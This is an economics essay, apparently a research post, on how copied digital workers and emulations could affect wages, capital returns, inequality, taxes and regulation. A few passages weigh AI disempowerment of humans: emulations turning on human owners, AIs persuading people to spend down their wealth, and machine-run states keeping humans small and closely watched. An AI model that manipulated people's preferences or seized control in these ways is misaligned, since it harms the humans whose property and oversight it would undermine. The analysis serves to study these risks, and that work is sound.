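The number of digital workers could grow faster than raw computing capacity. Running an AI agent also takes memory and fast links between chips, and newer hardware has improved on both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes four and a half years.

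Better software shortens the wait further. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a company with a fixed budget could run 1,000 times as many copies of equal ability after a little over three years. But the savings are largest for abilities that models gained recently, and employers often spend them on a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one.

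These growth rates depend on AI taking a rising share of the world's money and electricity. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five large technology companies would spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

Electricity supply is a firmer limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that at the start of 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. A thousand times as many chips of the same kind would need 10 terawatts, more than half of all the energy people now use for all purposes. More efficient chips would reduce this figure, but at some point the digital workforce can grow only as fast as the industry that supplies it.

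### Whether prices are near running cost

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. Hanson's rent formula gives a rough idea of what an owner must charge to recover that. At 5 percent interest, the rent per H100 equivalent is about $2.30 an hour if the hardware loses 35 percent of its value a year, or $1.40 if it loses 20 percent. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 13 cents an hour.

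Zhu's rental price of $2 for an H100 in 2024–2025 falls within this range. Companies that rented out chips at that price probably earned little more than their costs.

Their costs, however, include the profits of every hardware supplier. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the shortage in 2025 was in memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit. A supplier of a scarce part can charge more than it costs to make, so some of the scarcity rent may be in the price of the chip instead of the hourly rental.

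The big AI developers are also competing for a larger share of the hardware. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates exceed the growth in new capacity.

Margins are probably widest on the newest models, which have few rivals. In Du's data, the prices of these models have not fallen steadily. Falling prices for a fixed level of ability are therefore consistent with the Malthusian argument, but hardware is still too scarce to test the argument's forecast of where prices will settle.

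### Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks

Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks, based on two separate estimates. The first comes from history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industry took over. Growth sped up 250-fold at the first change and 67-fold at the second. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three and twelve weeks.

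Two past changes are very little evidence, and the calculation gives no reason to expect a third to resemble them. Hanson acknowledges that these regularities are poorly understood and rest on only a few data points.

Hanson's second estimate is based on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment. Today a factory owner who doubles the number of machines also needs twice as many workers, and people take two decades to raise and train. In an emulation economy, factories make the workers too, so the economy can grow faster. He expects emulations' ability to think faster than humans to contribute little to this growth.

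Machine tools reproduce quickly. Damon Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US industrial data to calculate how long each industry would take to make as much of its own product as was used, directly or through suppliers, to build it. Machine-tool makers would take about 29 days. If nothing else held them back, they could double their output in about 20 days, which fits Hanson's estimate well.

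But under the same assumptions, the whole economy could double no faster than every seven months. Factories need steel, buildings and power stations as well as machine tools, so all of these have to multiply together, and each industry uses up part of what the others make. Measuring how fast a factory produces its own mass leaves out most of these other industries.

### How fast a robot-run industry could double

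Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, builds a model from government tables that record what each of about 400 US industries buys from the others. In the model, robots costing $30,000 each replace manual workers and computers replace office workers, but every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

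Binder gets a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. This allows for construction delays, poorer ores and a costlier energy supply. If people consume a substantial part of the output, the economy takes 1.2 to 2.2 years to double.

The present economy could not start growing at that speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output, compared with 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Starting from today's industries and holding consumption steady, Binder finds that energy output first doubles in 4.3 years, then in 1.9 years, then in 1.5. Running every plant around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four.

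Better production methods would speed up growth. Manufacturers now use expensive, long-lasting machines to save on labour. With robot labour costing about 8 percent of a human wage, they could return to older methods that use more workers and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. They could also do without offices and build machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is of little use to an economy that will soon be a thousand times larger. Binder estimates that such changes, which need no new inventions, would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

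An engineer who commented on that essay estimated a doubling time of five weeks by assuming smaller machines. Many industrial processes run about five times faster at a fifth of the size, and a miniature industry could later build full-sized equipment. Some processes, such as heating in ovens, don't speed up when shrunk. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then run factories that replicate themselves, and eventually build products atom by atom.

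| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, present methods, some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 12 to 22 years |
| Binder, present methods, everything reinvested | 9 to 14 months | 7 to 12 years |
| Binder, existing methods adapted to cheap labour | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| Hanson, from past growth eras | 3 to 12 weeks | 7 months to 2.3 years |
| Engineer's estimate for miniature machine shops | 5 weeks | about a year |

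These estimates all apply after the transition, so the slow first doubling would add several years to the times in the last column. Binder's range is the best supported because it comes from records of what industries buy. Reaching Hanson's estimate of weeks would require new technology or a very different way of building.

### Construction and permits

The time it takes to build a factory matters more as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with a simple formula:

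g = r e^(−gL)

Here g is the growth rate, r is the rate at which finished equipment produces its own value in new equipment, and L is the delay before new equipment starts work. If a factory produces its own value ten times a year and there is no delay, the economy doubles in under four weeks. A two-week delay lengthens the doubling time to about five weeks, a six-month delay to three months, and a two-year delay to nearly eight months.

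An economy that doubles every month needs builders who can finish a factory in a few weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and most factories take one to two years. Hanson expects emulations to assemble buildings quickly from standard modules, though these buildings wouldn't last as long as ours.

Permits would add to the delay, but for the faster estimates Binder assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory time. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about the series, Binder defends a doubling time of about a year even under heavy regulation. That is easier to believe if at least some governments let builders start immediately.

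### Energy and chips

Energy is the tightest constraint in Binder's model. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown to a few times its current size, and burning enough coal to replace it would badly damage the climate. Today's large solar farms take about 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as went into making them and everything they depend on. An economy that ran on them would take about 17 months to double.

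Much lighter panels could change that. Binder sketches a solar power system designed to last only one year, with thin panels, batteries and long-distance power lines. Allowing for delays and for the factories that make it, such a system could double in ten days to a month. It would need a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. So energy supply could grow fast enough for Hanson's doubling time, but not with present technology.

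Chips are harder to judge. They are a small part of the cost of an automated economy, and data centres account for only about half a percent of its output. In Binder's model, if plants keep their present hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years when robots and computing both become ten times as expensive.

A reader of the first essay replied that money may not be able to speed up chipmaking, a complex industry whose plants take years to build, and that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. Another suggested that only the most advanced chips might be scarce, since older designs are easier to make in quantity. Binder was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but had not investigated it in detail. A chip shortage would be especially relevant to wages because it would limit the number of digital workers even if steel and power were plentiful.

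Some jobs may also resist automation. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who calibrate their model to past automation in the United States, expect that essential tasks machines do poorly will hold back total output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, so output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task.

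### What this means for human pay

Office workers would probably face competition before builders and plumbers do. Companies can run a digital lawyer on existing chips, but according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, each robot has to be built from physical parts. Binder projects that even with every plant running around the clock, there would be only hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year. Working day and night, 400 million robots could put in about as many hours as 1.7 billion people, or half the world's present workforce.

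A fast industrial build-out isn't necessarily bad for human wages, because it supplies workers with more equipment as well as more competitors. Under Barnett's formula, with the same exponents as before and no new ideas, a 20-fold fall in wages takes the following times once digital workers make up nearly the whole workforce:

| Growth of digital workforce | Growth of other capital | Time for wages to fall 20-fold |
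|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 3 percent a year | 8 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | doubles every year | 19 years |
| doubles every year | doubles every year | 43 years |

Wages fall fastest when chip factories expand quickly and everything else expands slowly, which is the case closest to what is happening now. The two longer cases would never be completed on Earth, because all the sunlight reaching the planet couldn't power that many workers at even a few watts each.

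When land is hard to replace, a smaller expansion is enough and would take much less time. If the economy doubles every year, the 36-fold expansion at an elasticity of 0.5 takes about five years, and the 7,200-fold expansion at 0.8 takes about 13.

At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, the same expansions would take five months and 13 months, so both would fit within an emulation era of a year or two. If land is as easy to replace as Barnett's formula assumes, wages would take 43 months to fall that far, which is longer than the era would last.

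## What capital owners and retired humans would receive

If digital workers earn only enough to cover their running costs, the rest of the value of their work goes to others. Customers get part of it through lower prices. Owners of whatever is still scarce get the remainder, and what is scarce changes as the economy grows.

In the trade that began with 1,000 contract lawyers, hardware is scarce at first. When factories have made only 10,000 computers, enough for ten times the original workforce, each $22,000 computer running around the clock earns its owner about $58,000 a year in scarcity rent, or $580 million in total. By the time there are 89,000 computers and pay has fallen to $2 an hour, the scarcity rent has disappeared. At 5 percent interest, the owners then make about $98 million a year from nine times as much hardware. Much of the gain from owning hardware therefore comes during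 the early shortage. Later gains depend more on owning land or firms with few rivals, or on reinvesting while the whole economy grows.

### Humans who retire on investments

Hanson expects most humans to live on income from capital. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson 2016) lists stock, patents and real estate among the assets that could support people who can no longer earn a wage. In his scenario, humans would control most of the Earth outside the emulations' cities. Emulations could easily afford to buy the rest of the planet, but Hanson thinks they would want little from it except energy, raw materials and cooling.

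In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that humans' share of all wealth will fall while their total wealth rises fast. Suppose an owner earns 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, and spends 2 percent of her wealth each year. Everyone else earns the same return and reinvests all of it. After about 35 years, her share of the world's wealth has halved, but she is about 16,000 times richer.

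How much better off she is depends on what she wants to buy. If factories can make as much of something as people will pay for, she can buy far more of it than before. But the supply of land is fixed, so if land stays the same fraction of total wealth, she can afford only half as much of it. If her wealth would once have bought 100 times the land needed to feed her, after about 230 years it would buy just enough.

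The example also assumes that she can live on 2 percent of her wealth. Someone who needs $24,000 a year and earns 30 percent must start with at least $80,000. A person who starts with $70,000 has to draw on the capital and runs out of money in about seven years. In that time, a person who starts with $90,000 reaches $160,000, and after 35 years has more than $360 million. The small difference at the start matters this much because neither person can go back to work.

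Faster growth lowers the threshold. If investments double every month, as they might in Hanson's emulation economy, about $2,900 would cover the same living costs indefinitely, provided that prices don't rise. But a high return doesn't help people who have nothing to invest, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Hanson acknowledges that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

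### Poor savers in a rich world

Bostrom described a less comfortable retirement in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*. Most humans are "idle rentiers", people who live on investments or state subsidies, but their income is tiny. Their society has superintelligent machines, anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality, but most of them may be unable to afford any of it. *Superintelligence 18* argues that this doesn't seem especially likely, since humans would do well if they owned some capital, kept it and didn't multiply too quickly.

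Large families alone could not make investors poor while returns are high. If each generation is twice as large as the last and a generation lasts 25 years, the number of heirs grows by 2.8 percent a year, far more slowly than wealth that grows by 28 percent a year. But if returns fell to 3 percent, a family that spends 2 percent of its wealth each year would add only 1 percent a year to its fortune, and the inheritance per person would halve about every 39 years. Heirs who upload themselves could divide a fortune much faster. If the number of one heir's copies doubled every month and they shared the inheritance equally, it would be split 4,096 ways after a year.

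A common pool that supports every newcomer, like the one in *Superintelligence 17*, could have the same problem even if most people never copied themselves. Suppose a fund pays $25,000 a year to each of eight billion humans and one million uploads. Its income grows by 30 percent a year, but the number of uploads doubles every month.

| Month | Uploads | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $25,000 |
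| 13 | 8.2 billion | $17,000 |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | $42 |

Uploads have a reason to stop copying themselves once the payment no longer covers a copy's running cost. At $2 an hour, a copy running at human speed costs about $17,500 a year, so if every copy ran at that speed, copying would likely stop around month 13. But a copy running at a thousandth of human speed costs about $18 a year. If such copies count as full claimants, the payment can keep falling until humans also receive about $18 a year. A fund could avoid this by paying only humans or by paying each clan a fixed amount.

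Rising land prices could impoverish humans even if no newcomers arrive. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, workers and capital grow 36-fold, output grows eightfold, and landowners end up with 80 percent of it, so rents rise 64-fold. An investor whose capital also grew 36-fold earns only 78 percent more, because each unit of capital earns much less. If she started with an income of $20,000 a year and rented a small plot for $1,000, she now earns about $36,000 and the rent is $64,000. If she had spent all her income instead of reinvesting some, her income would have fallen by 95 percent.

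In this case, humans who own land become rich, while those who rent it may be unable to afford food. Hanson's retired humans might do well as a group, since they control most of the Earth's surface, but that doesn't help those who own no land.

### Why Trammell and Patel want to tax capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argued that full automation would make wealth far more unequal even if nobody broke the law. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

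In the past, investment by the rich helped workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less and the people who can use them earn more. How strong this effect is depends on how easily capital can replace labour. The following table shows what happens when the capital stock doubles, if owners start with a third of all income and the number of workers stays the same:

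| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Owners' total income | Wages | Owners' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 28% | rise 44% | 20% |
| 2 | rises 61% | rise 14% | 41% |
| Perfect substitutes | doubles | unchanged | 50% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy, so the first row best describes the past. Once robots and computers can do all the work that people do, capital stays useful no matter how much of it there is. Further investment then raises wages little or not at all, and the owners' share of income approaches 100 percent.

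Ownership is already very unequal. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the public stock that households own, while the poorest half hold 1 percent. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

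Owning a house may not help much. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a modest house in Kansas City isn't used to make robots. Little of its price is for raw land, since a median American house costs as much as over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People in cities pay much of the price of housing to be near other people, which may matter less when they no longer need to be near their jobs.

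The gap would then keep widening. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private firms that small savers cannot invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Suppose large investors earn 30 percent and reinvest all of it, while a small saver earns 25 percent and spends 2 percent of her wealth. Her share of total wealth halves every 10 years instead of every 35, although her wealth still grows almost tenfold each decade.

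Today, poor countries can catch up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and young people can by earning wages and saving. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end both ways of catching up, so a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. They foresee more trusts that stop heirs from spending what they inherit, and more wealth in the hands of foundations that spend slowly.

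Their remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. In the example of the owner who spends 2 percent of her wealth, a yearly tax of 2 percent on those who reinvest everything would stop her share from falling. The tax would also slow growth, since an automated economy grows mainly by reinvesting.

The tax would have to be worldwide because investors can easily move their money by building their next factories in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 percent, this would take less than a year, so a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

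Trammell and Patel consider two taxes that would do less harm to growth. A tax on land and other natural resources doesn't discourage investment, but it can't raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5 percent of world income. They expect that share to rise, perhaps to 100 percent once robot factories and solar panels fill the world, but this could take a long time. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving. Such a tax could keep everyone fed, but ownership would still become concentrated, and political power might too.

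### Albrecht's reply

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) writes that labour's share of income could fall from 60 percent to 30 percent, but that it reaches zero only under extreme conditions, where machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever.

Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover interest and its own loss of value, as in Hanson's rent formula. Fast progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a machine must earn at least 33 percent of its price every year, however many machines already exist. If returns drop below that level, perhaps because land runs short, people stop adding capital and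 workers keep some share of income.

An industry run by robots could probably meet this requirement for a while. Binder estimates that such an economy could double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything, which implies a return of roughly 60 to 90 percent a year. Subtracting another 30 points for obsolescence still leaves far more than 3 percent. The requirement that returns stay high forever is much harder to meet because growth has physical limits. But if a shortage of land stops the growth, landowners may gain more than workers.

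Albrecht objects that savers can avoid the tax by saving less. If they insist on 3 percent after tax and the government takes 40 percent of the return, capital must earn 5 percent before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, which lowers wages as long as workers still need machines to work with. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their capital abroad, but it could not make them build more.

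This is a good reason not to introduce a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages. It has less force once machines replace workers perfectly, because wages then no longer depend on how much capital there is, as in the last row of the table. If investments earn 30 percent and savers need only 3 percent, they would still have plenty of reason to invest after a modest tax. The tax would slow growth, but it would give people without capital something to live on.

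Neither side's forecast of labour's *share* of income is enough to tell whether people would be poor. Trammell and Patel themselves say that wages could be very high after full automation.

### Whether owners could keep their property

All these forecasts assume that humans keep what they own. A share in a company is an entry in a database, and it is worth something only if those with power continue to respect it.

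In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among robots far more capable than ourselves to retiring to a foreign country. A retiree there has few skills to sell and should care more about whether the locals respect her property than whether they share her values. He thinks she is safest if they settle disputes with her under the same law they use among themselves.

Workers today could agree to rob everyone who has retired, but they don't. Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* argues that this is partly because such a theft would be hard to organise. It would also make the next theft easier, so many of the thieves would have to worry about becoming victims themselves. And retirees have friends and business partners who would warn them and take their side.

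Compassion probably protects retirees too, but digital minds might not have any. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* concludes that the law could survive without it. To rob a minority, plotters would have to recruit agents who together hold most of the power before the others found out and punished them. This could protect humans even if they had no power, as long as many powerful agents depended on the same law and none was stronger than the rest combined. The protection would be much weaker if there were an obvious line between humans and robots, because everyone could expect the theft to stop there. Separate laws for the two groups would be especially dangerous.

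In 1994 Robin Hanson warned that violence is more common between groups that live apart, but in his scenario in *The Age of Em*, humans live outside the emulations' cities and have no jobs in them. Bryan Caplan similarly objects in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that humans would be heavily outnumbered rentiers who own most of the wealth and contribute nothing, and that emulations would soon develop a separate identity.

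Caplan adds that emulations live through years in a single day, so a small risk in each generation adds up quickly. At a thousand times human speed, a generation of 25 subjective years lasts about nine days. If each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on humans, the total risk is about 8 percent over a two-year emulation era and 63 percent over 25 calendar years.

Hanson expects emulations to retire too, running slowly and living on savings. They might be allies for humans, since they would also want a stable society that respects old property. The temptation to rob humans would be strongest at the start, when they own the largest share of wealth, and should fade as that share shrinks. Hanson doesn't rule out danger from robots. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advises having humans and robots live intermingled and use the same institutions to keep the peace.

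Recent legal scholarship supports part of this. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would harm both. They propose giving AIs some of the rights corporations have, including the rights to make contracts and own property, so that AIs would have something to lose if the law broke down.

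But AIs that can own property can also save. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay replied that AIs, rather than the heirs of today's rich, would probably end up owning nearly all capital. New kinds of capital would appear quickly, and AIs would know better than humans which were worth buying. They might also spend very little on themselves, like the owners in the example who reinvest everything. Humans' share could therefore approach zero even if nobody stole from them.

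*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares retired humans to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years of it. At its usual growth rate, the industrial economy doubles about 7 to 13 times in that period. An economy that doubles every month would double that many times in about a year. The precedent is stronger evidence that humans would lose political control than that they would go hungry, because a class can lose its dominance without losing its income.

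Political control matters because governments enforce property rights. The same reader pointed out that states have needed humans as officials, soldiers and voters, and that AI could reduce all three needs at about the same time as it replaces workers. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because they could cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. The reader answered that viruses threaten humans much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have good reason to keep its human population small and closely watched.

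Humans might also give their wealth away. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but AIs that are much better at persuasion could change them, much as parents shape what a young child wants. If advisers persuaded the owner in the example to spend 10 percent of her wealth each year instead of 2, her share would halve every seven years. Each purchase would be legal, and she might be happy with all of them. Protecting her would take something like the laws against exploiting children, which restrict what children may agree to as well as what others may take from them.

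Economic models also usually assume that only humans consume. If AIs own wealth and have goals, they will spend their wealth on those goals, some of which may require land and energy that humans also need. Total output could then grow enormously while human consumption fell. Retired humans could keep all their shares and still be unable to outbid AIs that want farmland for data centres.

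## Whether local laws, taxes or worker cartels could hold wages up

Humans would depend less on their investments if governments or workers could keep wages above the cost of running a digital worker. Hanson told io9 that he assumes little regulation because such scenarios are easier to analyse, but that he expects many places to regulate eventually.

In the trade that began with 1,000 contract lawyers, free copying raised their number to about 89,000 and lowered the wage to $2 an hour. The table shows how several rules would change that outcome, assuming the same elasticity of 1.5, full compliance and no work coming in from other countries.

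| Rule | Clients pay per hour | Lawyers at work | Who collects the excess over $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | 89,000 | nobody |
| Minimum wage of $15 | $15 | 4,400 | lawyers with jobs, or their owners |
| Tax of $4 an hour on each copy | $6 | 17,200 | the government |
| Tax of $13 an hour on each copy | $15 | 4,400 | the government |
| Cap of 10,000 lawyers | $8.62 | 10,000 | permit holders |
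| Ban on copying | $40 | 1,000 | the original lawyers |

Any rule that holds the price above $2 also rewards people who run copies illegally. They would gain up to $4 an hour under the smaller tax and $38 under the ban.

### Minimum wages

A $15 minimum wage would give 4,400 lawyers a comfortable living but leave the other 85,000 without work. Stored copies cost almost nothing to keep, so every job would attract many applicants, who might compete by working harder or by secretly handing back part of their pay. If a company owns the lawyers, the minimum wage is in effect a minimum price, and the company keeps the extra $13.

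The law would also have to define an hour. An em running a thousand times faster than a human costs about $2,000 per clock hour, so a minimum of $15 per clock hour would not affect its wage. A minimum per subjective hour could work, but inspectors would need to know how fast each copy was running.

Hanson agreed that minimum wages could raise pay. But he expected businesspeople to evade them with hidden copies of themselves, and to try harder as the minimum rose. Stopping this might take draconian enforcement.

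### Taxes, caps and bans

In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, and wanted the money to go to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads.

In the example, a tax of $4 an hour raises the most money, about $69,000 an hour. If the 1,000 original lawyers retired and shared it, each would receive $69 an hour, up from the $40 they used to earn. Clients would still pay 85 percent less than before. If the elasticity of demand were 1 or lower, the tax could raise at most $38 an hour for each original lawyer, and only by keeping the price near $40.

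Hanson acknowledged that governments have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone, and that it would be hard to identify the losers. If each copy counts as a person, the tax would also take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, since copies left with $2 an hour would be supporting retired humans who receive $69. He thought especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, because they could make it harder to keep the peace.

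A cap creates the same scarcity rent as a shortage of computers, $6.62 an hour with 10,000 lawyers, but the rent goes to whoever holds the permits. A government that auctioned the permits would collect the rent, as it would with a tax. If it gave the permits away, the recipients would become rich.

Hanson expected a ban on uploads to fail. Without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop them anyway, and even a world government might miss copies hidden by cryptography. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the first uploads could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job before latecomers could compete. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and less equal. This is a good argument only against a ban that eventually breaks down.

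### Endowing each copy

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that societies with digital minds would have to either set conditions for creating new ones or risk vast numbers of minds that receive only what they need to do their jobs, work as hard as possible and end when they are no longer cost-effective. They prefer conditions, such as requiring a parent to set aside enough money to guarantee the new mind an adequate life. While the economy grew, people could also create some minds without setting money aside, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

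In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom suggest rationing permits to reproduce or requiring a bond beforehand. They argue that such rules are fair if we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, a few of them could bankrupt any welfare system, and societies would probably limit how often people used the machine.

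At 5 percent interest, it would take an endowment of about $350,000, or 16 times the price of a copy's computer, to cover the copy's running cost of $17,500 a year. A lawyer who saves $38 an hour would need about 9,200 hours to afford a copy, compared with 580 hours for the computer alone. But if investments doubled every month, about $24,000 would buy the computer and pay for its upkeep. The rule would therefore slow copying less in a faster-growing economy.

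The effect on wages depends on who receives the copy's earnings. If the parent may claim them, the endowment just prepays the running costs. The parent earns a normal return as long as the copy brings in $2 an hour, so copying continues, though more slowly, until pay falls to that level.

If a copy keeps its earnings, its creator makes no money from it, so far fewer people will create copies. But a copy whose endowment covers its upkeep can afford to work for $1 an hour. Endowments therefore protect copies from poverty better than they protect wages, and they don't help a human lawyer who has to compete with those copies.

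### One vote and one income for all copies

A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving rights to "citizen units" instead of individuals. A unit could be one person or a billion copies of that person. Every unit would have the same vote and the same basic income, whatever its size, and would have to support its own members. With a basic income of $25,000, someone who never made copies would keep all of it, while each member of a thousand-copy unit would get $25.

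This would stop people from making copies to win elections or collect payments, but it wouldn't hold wages up, because a unit would still gain from adding a copy that earns $3 an hour and costs $2 to run. People who never copied themselves could live on their basic income, but another commenter noted that most individuals would probably belong to large, crowded units. If 990 units had one member each and ten had a million each, 99.99 percent of individuals would live in those ten.

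Copies might also grow apart and want to leave their unit. The proposer suggested a yearly quota for new units, tied to economic growth. Applicants could stay in their old unit or run very slowly until a place opened. A critic asked how the law could protect members from abuse if their unit was allowed to delete them and could use that as a threat. Someone would also have to stop units from robbing one another. A commenter objected that any system is feasible if a single power can enforce whatever laws it likes.

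Votes matter for wages because copies could vote to repeal limits on copying. Bostrom and colleagues discuss splitting a parent's vote with each new copy, so that a clan's total stays the same. Hanson considers it feasible to give faster minds more votes, though this would require intrusive monitoring. It would stop clans from winning elections by running huge numbers of slow, cheap copies, but it would give more influence to anyone who could afford fast hardware.

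### Laws that deny AI ownership

Several American states are moving to prevent digital workers from being treated as legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

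Ohio's proposed H.B. 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill's definition of AI (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) covers any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving, which would probably include emulations.

Denying AI personhood affects which remedies are possible, though it doesn't limit how many copies a company can run. A digital worker that cannot own property can't keep a minimum wage or hold an endowment in its own name. A government could still tax the company that owns it, or limit how many copies the company runs.

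### Why higher pay could encourage slavery

*Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog, uses Russian history to warn that holding ems' pay above their running cost could make it profitable to enslave them. It quotes the economist Paul Krugman's explanation that nobody gains from enslaving workers unless free workers earn substantially more than their upkeep. By 1300 Europe was so crowded that serfdom had withered away. Russian landowners introduced it mainly in the sixteenth century, when gunpowder had opened the steppes to settlement and labour was scarce.

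If an em costs $10 a year to create and free ems earn $100, many people might be tempted to copy ems against their will and torture them into working on hidden computers. Finding these slaves could require continually inspecting every object that might contain a computer. The post concludes that letting wages fall to near subsistence would be safer.

In the example, a stolen lawyer would earn its captor $13 an hour under a $15 minimum wage, but nothing once pay had fallen to $2. Pay can also be high because computers are scarce, but then the captor could make just as much by renting out the computer. The temptation to steal workers arises when a minimum wage, tax or cap keeps pay high while computers are cheap. The hidden workers need not be slaves, since many uploads might willingly work for $3 an hour if the alternative was not running at all. An employer would also have less reason to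 fear sabotage from them.

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, even at low wages. He argues that most people won't see ems as human, and that humans will at first choose which brains to copy. Employers could choose docile people, test a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, and then punish any copy that performed worse than the tested copies. If he is right, low wages would not prevent slavery, which removes much of the case against a minimum wage.

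But owners may not know as much about their workers as Caplan assumes. Peter McCluskey commented that if an owner checked on ordinary ems once a day, about three or four years would pass for the ems between checks. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. In *The Future of Slavery*, the post Caplan was answering, Hanson had argued that full control through pain was more common in simple jobs such as picking cotton, while slaves in complex jobs often made more of their own decisions and kept some of what they earned. He expected most em jobs to be complex, and thought lending to workers would usually be as profitable as owning them.

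One reader added that if ems earned only 0.1 percent more than subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1 percent would use up the owner's profit. At $2 an hour, that profit is a fifth of a cent an hour. With a $15 minimum wage, an owner could spend several dollars an hour on guards and still make money.

### How many rivals a cartel would need

Workers could also try to limit copying without help from the law. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, and he later expected clans to negotiate wages as a group. If only one clan could do the job, it would charge $6 an hour. The next table shows what happens when several equally good clans each choose the most profitable number of lawyers to run, given how many the others are running.

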